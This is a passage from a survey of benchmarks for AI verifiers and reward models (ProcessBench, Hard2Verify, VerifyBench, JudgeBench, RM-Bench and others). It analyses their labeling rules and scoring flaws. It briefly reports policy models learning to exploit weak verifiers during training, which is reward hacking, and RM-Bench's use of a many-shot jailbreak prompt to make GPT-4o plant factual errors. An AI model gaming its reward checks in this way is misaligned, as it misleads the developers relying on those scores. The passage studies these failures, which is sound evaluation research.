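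Someone who only wants right answers may not need a verifier that can find the wrong step. Gan and colleagues trained a small process reward model on a mix of PRM800K's step labels and final-answer labels. When they removed the step labels, its ProcessBench score fell from 65.8 to 56.2, but best-of-N accuracy on MATH problems fell by only 0.2 points. The loss was larger in reinforcement learning, where the trained model's average accuracy dropped from 65.4% to 61.6%. Both tests scored only final answers, so they would not show whether the reasoning had become worse.

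### Hard2Verify and the steps after a mistake

A proof has no final answer to compare with an answer key. Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce built Hard2Verify mainly for proofs and released it in October 2025. They took 80 problems from recent competitions, including the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the 2024 Putnam, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. After removing badly structured responses, they had 200 left, with 1,860 steps in total. Open-ended problems account for 78.5% of the responses, compared with about 10% in ProcessBench.

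Fifty-two annotators worked on the labels, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. On average, grading a response took 90 minutes and reviewing it took another 63, or more than 500 hours for all 200 responses. The annotators had official solutions and could use the internet, Python and language models. Three rounds of review settled their disagreements, and no responses were dropped. Hard2Verify therefore keeps the kind of disputed case that ProcessBench discards, but some of its labels probably reflect a reviewer's ruling rather than independent agreement among several experts.

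The annotators also followed stricter rules. A step that cites a theorem is wrong unless the theorem's conditions hold, and a step that builds on an earlier mistake is wrong even if its own calculation is correct.

PRMBench, which Song and colleagues published in 2025, uses a third rule. Its builders took correct solutions from PRM800K and had a language model insert mistakes, which people then checked. Its standard score treats only the altered steps as wrong. The shirt problem from earlier (a $40 shirt, 25% off, with a $5 voucher) shows how the three rules differ:

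| Step | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of 40 is 10 | Before the first error | Correct | Correct |
| 40 minus 10 is 35 | First error | Wrong | Wrong |
| 35 minus 5 is 30 | No label | Wrong | Correct |

A verifier can therefore lose points on one benchmark for following another's rule. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) told its verifiers to mark everything after a mistake as wrong. PRMBench's standard score would have penalized every verifier that followed this instruction, so the paper used accuracy on the first error instead.

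The rules also give different weight to the same mistake. In ProcessBench, each solution counts once. Hard2Verify has 780 wrong steps in 158 faulty responses, about five per response, and only one in each response can be the first error. Its step-level score therefore depends heavily on whether a verifier follows the consequences of a mistake through the rest of the proof. PRMBench avoids disputes about consequences, but its errors are planted and may not resemble natural ones.

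### Scores on Hard2Verify in October 2025

Of the 1,860 steps, 1,080 are correct, so a verifier that approves every step has a plain accuracy of 58%, but a balanced accuracy of 50% and a balanced F1 of zero. GPT-4.1 came close to approving every step. It caught only 14% of the wrong steps but still had a plain accuracy of 63%.

A whole response, however, counts as correct only if every step is correct. The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 responses pass, so approving every response would be right only 21% of the time.

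GPT-5 had the highest balanced F1 on all three of the benchmark's tasks: 85.8 for judging each step, 89.5 for judging whole responses and 69.7 for identifying the first error. The last score rose to 75.7 when the researchers took the first error from its step-by-step verdicts instead of asking for it directly. In those verdicts, GPT-5 flagged an error in 94% of the faulty responses but located the first error correctly in only about 68%. In roughly a quarter, it flagged an error but chose the wrong step as the first. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of verification mistake, which the usual scores don't distinguish from missing the error.

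Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best process reward model on ProcessBench at the time, scored 78.3 there but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. Llama 3.3 70B fell even further, from 58.0 to 2.5, because it correctly located the error in only two of the 158 faulty responses. Hard2Verify has much harder problems than ProcessBench and solutions from much stronger models, and most of its responses are proofs. According to Pandit and colleagues, process reward models are also at a disadvantage because they learn to judge whether a step could still lead to a correct short answer rather than whether the step is valid.

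The fall is real, but the score of 37.3 is less precise than it looks, and not as bad. The published rates match 10 right verdicts on 18 correct responses and 23 right verdicts on 82 faulty ones, so the score apparently covers only about half of the benchmark. With only 18 correct responses, changing two or three verdicts on them would move the score noticeably. Pandit and colleagues also call the score worse than random guessing, which they assume would score 50. That baseline is too high, because a guesser has to pick out the step with the error. A guesser who answered "no error" half the time and otherwise picked one of nine steps at random would score about 10.

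Hard2Verify's comparison of solving and checking shows only that models check their own solutions better than a verifier that approves every step. For each problem, the paper plots the share of steps that a model got right as a solver against the share that it correctly judged as a verifier of its own solution. The second share was nearly always higher, which the paper takes as a sign that checking is easier than solving. This is a much stronger claim than the result supports. A verifier that approves everything would have exactly equal shares, since it is right on every correct step and wrong on every other.

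It is also unclear whether models are especially bad at spotting their own mistakes. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), which tests models on research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, concludes that a model judges other models' proofs competently but its own poorly. On Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own responses than in any other model's. However, GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's responses, so Gemini's mistakes may have been harder to spot.

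### Datasets of graded proofs

Most collections of graded proofs have one label per proof instead of one per step. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges marked each proof as correct or incorrect and wrote a justification. They flagged fewer than 3% of their verdicts as uncertain. That is lower than the rate of disagreement over ProcessBench, but the two figures measure different things. A judge can be confident in a verdict that another judge would dispute, and judging a whole proof doesn't require picking out a wrong step.

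*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) introduced ProofBench, in which experts graded 435 model-written proofs for 145 competition problems on the olympiad scale from 0 to 7. The paper also presents an automatic grader that is given a reference solution and a marking scheme. Its grades differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. The proofs it picked as the best of 16 averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for picks based on the experts' grades and 2.48 for those of a simple right-or-wrong verifier.

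*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduces IMO-GradingBench, another set of human-graded olympiad proofs. The paper also presents an automatic grader built from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but uses human experts for all its main results.

Even experts need to decide what counts as "correct". In *QEDBENCH* (2026), graders mark university-level proofs under two standards. One follows the textbook definitions of a particular course, and the other lets a proof skip steps that a specialist would find trivial, so a proof can fail the first standard but pass the second.

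Automatic graders vary far more than this. In *MathNet* (2026), four models graded Claude Opus 4.5's solutions to 35 olympiad problems. GPT-4.1 gave them 31%, Llama 4 gave them 72%, and human experts gave them 47%. The four models' average was 46%, close to the experts' score, but their average for GPT-5's solutions was 87%, ten points above the experts' 77%.

### Checking proofs without a frontier model

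Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* that we do not. They tested two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four open models with 20 to 122 billion parameters on proofs from IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and ProofArena. They counted a proof as correct only if it had 7 points.

Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also less consistent. When each model was asked the same question three times, the share of proofs with three identical verdicts was up to 25 points lower for the smaller models than for the frontier models. Prompt wording mattered more than the choice of model. A strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's score by 27 points because it led the model to reject correct proofs.

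On average, the small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often than the frontier models did, but the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. The researchers found two typical failures: the verifier either repeated the flawed argument and approved it, or supplied a missing argument itself and passed the proof as complete.

To counter this, they had a coding agent search for prompts that make the verifier look for particular faults. One prompt uses the second failure to detect errors by telling the verifier to repair the proof and reject it if it needed repairs. The final version makes twelve calls with eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. On ProofBench, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%, above both frontier models.

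The search used part of IMO-GradingBench, so the gains on the other two datasets are better evidence. The comparison is also between twelve calls to a small model and one call to a large one. It shows that a developer can verify competition proofs without a frontier model, but not that the small model is as good a verifier as the large one when both get the same help.

Wang and colleagues reached a similar result on Hard2Verify with panels of models. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, listed defects separately and then debated them until they agreed. The panel's balanced F1 on steps was 82.3, compared with 83.9 for GPT-5.4, 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 69.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each working alone. Running the whole benchmark cost $12.35 with the panel and $79.13 with Opus.

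Most of the gain came from pooling what the copies found. A union of their findings did about as well as the debate in several panels, while majority voting did much worse because the panel members rarely flagged exactly the same steps. Pandit and colleagues had similarly found that majority voting over quick verdicts from gpt-oss-20b brought no improvement, although letting the model think longer did.

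Part of the panel's advantage may come from the prompt. Wang and colleagues asked for a list of specific defects, whereas Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step. A model listing defects will naturally name the step with the mistake and leave out the later steps that depend on it, and Hard2Verify counts those omissions as misses. gpt-oss-120b alone scored 74.6 under the original prompt, while its best single copy scored 69.3 under the new one. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1 under the original prompt. Wang and colleagues compared the two prompts only on GPT-5.4, which lost 1.4 points.

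### The latest scores

In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four commercial models and several versions of Qwen3-4B on the main benchmarks. They trained one version on PRM800K and another on labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. To make the Lean labels, a model wrote each step of a proof in both ordinary language and Lean. If Lean rejected a step and a second model classified the error as mathematical rather than syntactic, that step and all later ones counted as wrong.

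| Verifier | ProcessBench (balanced F1) | Hard2Verify, whole responses (balanced accuracy) | PRMBench (first-error accuracy) | IMO-GradingBench (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 74.3 | 37.1 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on Lean labels | 74.9 | 72.8 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 48.6 | 80.7 |
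| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 47.6 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 48.6 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 47.1 | 83.2 |

ProcessBench no longer separates strong verifiers from weak ones. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K beats GPT-5.6 Sol there and comes within two points of the best Claude model. On Hard2Verify, it trails both by at least 20 points, and it did little better than chance when picking correct proofs for IMO-level problems from several candidates. None of the four commercial models matches the 87.9 that Zheng and colleagues reported for o1-mini on ProcessBench in December 2024, although the prompts differed. Most likely, the remaining points on ProcessBench depend on the annotators' conventions and mistakes. A model trained on PRM800K's human labels, many of them for the same kind of problem, could have learned similar conventions.

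PRMBench scores span an even narrower range, with only about six points between an untrained small model and the best frontier model. Every verifier misses more than half of the items. As with ExpertQA in document fact-checking, this pattern suggests a problem with the labels or the scoring rule more than a lack of mathematical skill in the verifiers.

Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench still show large differences between models, so they don't support replacing a frontier model with a 4-billion-parameter one. The open models that did well for Naik and colleagues and for Wang and colleagues were at least several times larger than that. But small gaps between the top models mean little. Hard2Verify has only 42 correct responses, so a different verdict on one of them changes balanced accuracy by 1.2 points, more than the gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

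Labels from Lean avoid the cost of human experts, but some are wrong. In a blind check, Claude Opus 5 found that 13 of 30 flagged steps in each of the two most common error categories were sound. These steps had usually been flagged because their formal versions failed.

### Research-level proofs

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* introduced two test sets for new research, which is harder to check than competition problems because it has no official solutions. The first contains 100 mathematics papers whose authors later announced a correction, with 109 known errors in total. The verifier must find the faulty lemma or theorem in the full paper. GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of the known errors even after eight attempts per paper. It also flagged several other places per paper, but some of these may be real errors that the authors never mentioned, so the exact rate of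 false alarms can't be measured on this set.

ProcessBench and Hard2Verify both give a verifier credit for locating an error even if it explains the error incorrectly. But the explanation matters in practice. When Wang and colleagues had Nemotron retry the AIME problems on which the panel had flagged its work, it succeeded 71.2% of the time when told only which steps were suspect, and 76.2% when also given the explanation.

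In the second test set, a verifier must reject a flawed proof for the right reason. The set uses proofs that AI systems wrote for First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research and referee the attempts. It includes only proofs that the referees unanimously judged either essentially flawless or in need of major revision. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors the referees had identified when it read each proof directly, and 66% when it first rewrote the proof as short, self-contained pieces and checked each one separately. In both cases, about three quarters of its objections matched a referee's. However, the set has only 16 proofs, and just three are correct, which is far too few to measure how often a verifier would reject a correct research proof.

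## Labels taken from known answers: VerifyBench, JudgeBench and RM-Bench

Unlike proofs, questions with short final answers usually have an answer key, so a benchmark builder can label responses by comparing them with the key instead of paying experts to read every step. Both benchmarks called VerifyBench show the verifier this reference answer and test whether it can tell if a response matches. JudgeBench and RM-Bench withhold the evidence behind their labels, so the verifier has to work out which of two responses is right.

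### Why matching answers is hard

A verifier with a reference answer only has to compare the response with it, but a correct response can look very different from the reference. In one example from *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), the reference answer for a particle's path is y = (2/3)x − 20/3, and a model answers x = (3/2)y + 10, which is the same line. The benchmark's annotators also accepted "NaCl" for "sodium chloride" and quantities in other units if the conversion was valid.

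Algebra settles the first of these cases, but others require deciding how to interpret the question. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a different benchmark with the same name, includes a question about a girl who picks five apples and leaves six on the tree. It asks for the difference between the two numbers, and the reference answer is 1. One response subtracts six from five and gets −1. The annotators accepted it, but an open OpenAI model rejected it because the signs differ.

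Long answers cause a different problem. Another item asks for 19 words in alphabetical order. The words in the response are in the correct order, but "cortex" and "foot" are missing, so the answer is wrong. A verifier that only skims the list will miss the omissions.

While labeling a benchmark for their verifier, CompassVerifier, Liu and colleagues recorded more than 30 such patterns as rules. Under these rules, if the reference lists several acceptable answers, a response needs to give only one, unless the question asks for all of them. An interval that wrongly includes an endpoint counts as incorrect. If a response starts with a wrong answer and then corrects it, it counts as correct.

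Some of these rules conflict. One accepts a response that answers every part of a question in its reasoning, even if it never collects the answers at the end. Another rejects a response that gives a different number of final answers than the reference. Both rules apply to a response that solves three parts but states only the last one as its final answer, so a person has to decide.

Human annotators aren't always consistent either. Two of Yan and colleagues' examples ask for an animal's color, which the solver has to infer from similar animals. In the first, the reference answer is "yellow", and the annotators labeled as correct a response that calls yellow possible but "not explicitly stated". In the second, the reference answer is "white", and they labeled as incorrect a response that says nobody can determine the color from the text. Neither response commits to an answer, so the annotators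 apparently gave credit for mentioning the right color.

At least one label looks like a mistake. The reference answer to a geometry question is e ≥ (√5 + 1)/2, and the response gives e ≥ √((3 + √5)/2). These are equal, because squaring (√5 + 1)/2 gives (3 + √5)/2. The verifier worked this out and accepted the response, but the response is labelled "incorrect", and Yan and colleagues present the case as a verifier error.

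### Two benchmarks called VerifyBench

Two benchmarks are called VerifyBench. One is by Yan and colleagues, mainly at Zhejiang University and Meituan, and the other is by Li, Li and colleagues, mainly at Peking University and Ant Group. They have little in common apart from the name and the task. The table also includes VerifyBench-Hard, the Zhejiang group's harder set, and VerifierBench, which came with CompassVerifier.

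| | Zhejiang VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | Peking VerifyBench | VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,989 | 2,817 |
| Questions | General, logical and mathematical reasoning, from 41 sources | Same sources | University and competition questions in four sciences | Mathematics, science, knowledge and general reasoning |
| Responses from | 22 models | Open models only | One model, QwQ-32B | More than 50 models |
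| Labels | Two annotators, a third if they disagree | Same | Two annotators and a reviewer | People, for items on which models disagreed |
| Correct responses | 50% | 29% | 45% | 39% |

For the Zhejiang VerifyBench, 22 models answered 8,000 questions, and Llama 3.3 70B gave each response a first label. Annotators, who could see Llama's labels, then checked four responses per question. The researchers kept 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and split them equally among four answer types (numbers, expressions, multiple choice and free text).

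Strong models have nearly solved this set. gpt-oss-120b scored 95.9% and GPT-4o 93.2%, while Math-Verify, a rule-based program that compares mathematical expressions, scored 67.0%. The program did worst on free text and multiple-choice answers, which it was not built for. The stronger models had trouble with answers that contain several values. GPT-4o scored 87.1% on these, compared with 94.8% on numerical answers overall. A common mistake was to reject the right values because they came in a different order.

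VerifyBench-Hard contains responses that split five verifiers three to two. gpt-oss-120b and the largest CompassVerifier share the highest score, 87.9%. Because 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything would score 70.9%. GPT-4o's 72.6% is barely better than that, and Qwen3-235B's 70.6% is slightly worse. Math-Verify beats both with 76.0%, probably because it is strict and most of the responses are wrong. Balanced accuracy would have avoided this problem.

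The selection also lowers the scores of the five verifiers used to make it. At most three of them were right about any item, so their average could be no higher than 60% if they gave the same verdicts again. Their published average is 60.6%. One of them, Qwen3-32B, falls from 95.8% on the ordinary set to 71.8% on the hard one, partly because of the selection.

To test whether the scores matter in practice, Yan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with each of five verifiers. Verifiers with higher VerifyBench scores generally led to larger gains in mathematics, and weak ones could make the model worse. The four verifiers that were language models scored from 61% to 95%, so the experiment supports using VerifyBench to avoid a bad verifier, but not to choose between two that score 94% and 95%. It also doesn't rule out the problem that Huang and colleagues found, where a model learned to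 exploit a verifier that had improved on a static test.

### The Peking set and CompassVerifier

QwQ-32B's responses in the Peking VerifyBench average 4,553 tokens (word fragments) and often change direction, so finding the final answer is part of the verifier's task. Li, Li and colleagues tested verifiers under four conditions, combining two inputs (the extracted answer or the whole response) with two output limits (8 or 4,000 tokens). Models that reason before they answer gave no valid verdict within 8 tokens.

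With the whole response and the longer limit, the general model Qwen3-14B had the highest accuracy, 91.1%, and accepted 93.7% of the correct responses. xVerify-9B-C, a model trained for verification, was almost as accurate, at 90.9%, but accepted only 88.7% of the correct responses, and just 65% of those in mathematics. The paper concludes that specialized verifiers tend to be strict and general ones lenient. A strict verifier used in training withholds the reward from many correct answers, especially those in an unusual form.

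The paper describes about 1,000 questions per subject, but its overall accuracy scores are consistent with the subject scores only if biology contributed about 250. The published rates also imply that about 88% of the physics responses were correct, so a verifier that accepted every response would have beaten Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 86.7% in physics. Agreement between annotators was high, at 0.88 to 0.92, but all the responses come from one model, so the benchmark covers only that model's ways of writing an answer.

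Liu and colleagues built VerifierBench by discarding the easy cases. They removed responses on which small models agreed, then those on which DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict under several prompts, and had people label the rest. They also added a third label, "invalid", for broken questions and for responses that stop midway or repeat themselves. Invalid cases make up 7% of the set, and general models are poor at recognizing them. Liu and colleagues warn that a model in training could exploit this weakness.

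On VerifierBench, the largest CompassVerifier was right on 90.8% of the items and GPT-4.1 on 81.1%. But CompassVerifier was trained on other data from the same collection, so its shared first place on VerifyBench-Hard is better evidence of its quality. When CompassVerifier supplied the rewards for training a small model, that model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 2.7% to 21.2%. With rewards from Math-Verify, a rule-based program, it rose only to 8.9%. With a general model, Qwen3-14B, it rose to 19.8%, so most of CompassVerifier's gain over Math-Verify came from using a language model at all.

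### JudgeBench: one model's right and wrong answers

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) hide the reference answer from the verifier in *JudgeBench*. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept the ones it got right only some of the time. Each pair consists of one correct and one incorrect response, and the verifier has to pick the correct one. The benchmark, published at the machine learning conference ICLR, has 350 pairs: 154 on academic knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming.

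Pairs from two different models would be easier to make, but also easier to judge. If the stronger model usually writes the correct response, a verifier can score well by recognizing that model's style. A verifier might also favor responses it wrote itself. Neither tendency helps it pick the correct response when both come from GPT-4o. The method also selects for difficult pairs, because a model that can't answer a question consistently will probably struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

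A model may still hedge more or write more when it gets something wrong, and a verifier could learn to use these cues instead of checking the answer. The method also puts a model at a disadvantage when it judges pairs built from its own answers. When Tan and colleagues built 270 new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%.

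Each question came with a program for checking answers, but these programs sometimes reject a right answer because of its format. A pair containing such an answer would label a correct response "incorrect", or could let the verifier succeed by noticing the odd format. The researchers had GPT-4o mini check every response as well and dropped those on which it disagreed with the program. They inspected the disagreements by hand and found that format had caused them. A response that both checks mislabeled would remain in the benchmark.

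The verifier judges each pair twice, once in each order. It passes if it picks the correct response both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. It fails if it picks a different response each time or declares a tie both times.

*JudgeBench* puts chance at 50%, which is right for reward models because their scores don't depend on the order of the answers. For a prompted verifier that guesses, the both-orders rule lowers chance to 25%. Several fine-tuned verifiers that the paper places below random guessing scored 25 to 40%, which is no worse than chance under that rule. The same problem affects the paper's conclusion that reward models match much more powerful language models. A Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 64.3%, but Claude failed every pair where its verdict changed with the order, while the reward model would get about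 half of its guesses right.

| Verifier | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Programming | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |
| o1-preview | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |

These models date from early 2025 or before, so the table is little help in judging current ones. In the table, more reasoning before the verdict helped o3-mini, which scored 70.6% at low effort and ten points higher at high effort. Of the 67 pairs it still failed at high effort, 50 were knowledge questions. The model may have lacked facts that longer reasoning can't supply, or the source dataset may contain wrong answers.

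### Whether correctness should outrank style

Tan and colleagues judge responses first on whether they follow the instruction, then on correctness, and only then on style. If the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", the wrong answer "Barcelona" beats the true statement "1+1=2" because it is an attempt to answer the question. When both responses address the question, the correct one should win even if its style is plainer.

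These benchmarks take their labels from known answers mainly because ordinary raters can't check a hard answer in the time they have. Raters instead pick whichever response sounds more plausible or is longer. When that response is wrong, a benchmark that uses their votes as labels penalizes a verifier for rejecting it.

This principle is convincing for questions with one right answer, which are the only kind in JudgeBench. It doesn't help with a request like the one for a retirement present, where neither response is wrong, or settle how to weigh a trivial slip in a helpful response against a flawless response that is nearly useless. JudgeBench also applies the principle only to final answers. Most of its knowledge questions have up to ten options, so a model can reach the right letter by bad reasoning. A careful verifier that prefers a well-argued response ending with the wrong letter is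 then marked wrong.

### RM-Bench: crossing errors with style

JudgeBench tries to keep style equal, whereas *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies it deliberately to measure how much it affects reward models' scores. One example has three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. The second wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The third repeats this error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. One reward model scored them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66. The error lowered the score by only 0.01, and the longer wrong answer scored higher than the correct one.

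RM-Bench has about 1,330 prompts, and the researchers made its pairs in several ways:

- For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, and a jailbreak prompt with many examples then made it insert factual errors. People checked that the original was correct and that the error was really there.
- For mathematics and programming, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and stored answers or unit tests identified a right and a wrong response. These errors are natural, as in JudgeBench.
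- For harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the chosen response helps and the rejected one refuses.
- For harmful requests, GPT-4o's refusal is the chosen response, and an uncensored Llama model wrote the rejected one.

In the last group, which has 284 prompts (about a fifth of the benchmark), the two responses in a pair come from different models, although the introduction to *RM-Bench* says they come from the same one. A reward model may detect the Llama model's style in those pairs. Only the chat part, the smallest with 129 prompts in the final count, contains planted factual errors, which the paper presents as typical of the method.

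GPT-4o then rewrote each response so that it exists in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Three chosen and three rejected versions give nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Chosen: detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
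| Chosen: detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In RM-Bench's easy comparisons, the correct response has the more elaborate style, while in its hard comparisons the wrong response does. *AdaJudge* (2026), a reward modeling paper that still uses RM-Bench, describes the three difficulty levels the same way.

In 2024, one of the best reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1% over all nine comparisons. Nemotron-340B-Reward, more than 40 times as large, averaged 69.5%. On hard comparisons, where style favors the wrong answer, the best models reached only 46.6%. Liu, Yao and colleagues call this worse than random guessing, but comparing it with 50% can mislead, because a reward model that responded only to style would score 0% on hard comparisons and 100% on easy ones. A model that scores 46.6% preferred the correct answer almost half the time despite the style, so the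 score doesn't show that it was unable to tell right answers from wrong ones.

That pull varies greatly between subjects. In chat, a concise correct answer averages 40 tokens and the Markdown version 423. In programming, the averages are 503 and 664, because code is hard to summarize. A "hard" chat comparison can therefore compare a single sentence with a page of text, while a hard programming comparison is between two long responses. The best measure of style bias is the gap between easy and hard scores within one subject.

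Even normal comparisons don't fully control for length. In chat, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the correct ones 351, so a reward model biased toward long answers scores lower there too. In mathematics the lengths are almost equal. Rewriting is also risky because a summary can leave out the sentence that contains the error.

### Whether a verifier can grade what it cannot solve

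Checking an answer should be easier than finding one, since the verifier can look for a single mistake. On JudgeBench it mostly wasn't. Tan and colleagues had four models solve the questions themselves and compared their accuracy with their scores as verifiers:

| Model | Solving, overall | Judging, overall | Solving, programming | Judging, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
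| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

All four models were better at writing programs than at telling working programs from faulty ones, but in mathematics they were better at judging answers than at solving problems. The average solving and judging scores can't show whether a model misjudges the same questions it fails to solve. GPT-4o's solving score is near 50% partly because the benchmark consists of questions it answered inconsistently.

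*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examines individual questions from a set of 160 that finance professionals wrote with model answers. One question is what expense a company should record for a telephone lease in its first nine months. The company has paid $3,000, but the correct expense is $7,875 because accounting rules spread the total cost evenly over the lease. An answer of $3,000 sounds reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the rule.

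Adding 40 questions from MT-Bench, an older set of chat questions, brought the total to 1,200 responses from six models. Three annotators graded each response, with professionals grading the finance questions. All three agreed on 54% of the responses, and the researchers dropped the 14% that had no clear majority. The researchers knew which questions each model had answered correctly, so they could compare its verdicts on those questions with its verdicts on the rest.

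Without a correct reference answer, verifiers agreed well with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. The gap was largest when GPT-4o chose between two responses using its own answer as the reference. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. Part of this gap is expected, because a verifier that compares responses with a wrong answer will reject the right ones.

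When the verifiers had human-written references, they regained most of the lost agreement, which counts against another possible explanation, that some questions are hard for anyone to grade. With such a reference, Qwen2.5 7B could even give better verdicts than the much stronger GPT-4o without one. Yan and colleagues found that their verifiers also depended on reference answers. Without them, Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and most other models lost between 5 and 19 points.

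A reference helps only if it is right. Krumdick and colleagues falsified some references by hand and tested them on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Agreement with the experts had a kappa of 0.69 with a correct reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a falsified one. Such errors also occur by accident. GPT-4 wrote the original references for the 40 MT-Bench questions, and 15 of those references were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

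Solving a question and grading answers to it are therefore closely linked, but a verifier can sometimes find a contradiction in a response without knowing the answer. In the study by Naik and colleagues, prompts that named particular faults helped smaller models check competition proofs well. Such prompts are of little use for a factual question if the verifier does not know the fact.

### When a reference makes verdicts worse

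*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests verifiers on the work of agents that call software tools, where later calls depend on the results of earlier ones. Each request has an easy, a medium and a hard wording, all with the same correct sequence of calls. The verifiers judged the work both with and without seeing this sequence, giving 321,648 verdicts in total.

Without the reference, agreement on hard requests was between 77% and 82% for verifiers of all sizes. Revising the prompt raised agreement by at most one point when verifiers judged the work of capable agents. *AgentJudgeBench* attributes this ceiling to the task. Showing verifiers the reference made agreement fall less from easy to hard requests, but it lowered the scores of two of the strongest verifiers, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9 points and GPT-5.4 by 1.5. The paper suggests that these two relied too heavily on the reference.

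This fits the finance results if the difference comes from how many answers are acceptable. The lease has one correct expense, but an agent can often complete a task by more than one route. A verifier that accepts only the stored route will reject valid alternatives. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) found this failure in rule-based checks. Experts reviewed more than 1,300 runs by web agents and accepted many that the rules had rejected.

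The ceiling may also come partly from the labels. When the verifiers had the reference, QwQ-32B agreed most with the program that supplied the labels, but gpt-oss-120b agreed most with people. If the program differs from human judgment on hard requests, a verifier can't get much above 82% by judging better, but it could by imitating the program.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A verifier that picks between two responses is often right by luck. If it can identify the correct response in 60% of the pairs and picks at random in the rest, it will score 80%, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be luck. JudgeBench's both-orders rule catches many of these lucky verdicts, but not those from a verifier that consistently picks the longer response and happens to be right.

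*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) examined models' explanations to measure how often a right answer comes with flawed reasoning. On preference pairs with written human critiques, models frequently chose the right response but gave a flawed critique. When they chose the wrong response, the critique was nearly always flawed too. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare. The paper attributes the difference to the number of possible answers, since it is hard to reach a specific number by bad reasoning but easy to pick the right one of two responses.

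Both halves of this result depend on Gemini 2.5 Pro's grading. For preference pairs, Gemini counted a critique as good if it resembled the human one, so a critique that found a different but real fault could count as flawed. The mathematical half also looks too favorable compared with ProcessBench, where experts found wrong steps in nearly a fifth of the MATH solutions that reached the right answer. Weaker models wrote those solutions, which may explain part of the difference, but a model grader probably also misses errors that experts would catch.

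*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) argues for aligning the reasoning of reward models as well as their verdicts. It reduces each written evaluation to a list of specific faults so that evaluations can be compared. The instructions are to drop vague remarks such as "needs improvement", merge duplicates and add nothing that the evaluation didn't mention. Such a list can distinguish a verifier that found the false statement about Schrödinger's cat from one that chose the same response for its tone. JudgeBench and RM-Bench would give both verifiers the same credit for that pair.

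## Human votes and correctness in one suite: Preference Proxy Evaluations

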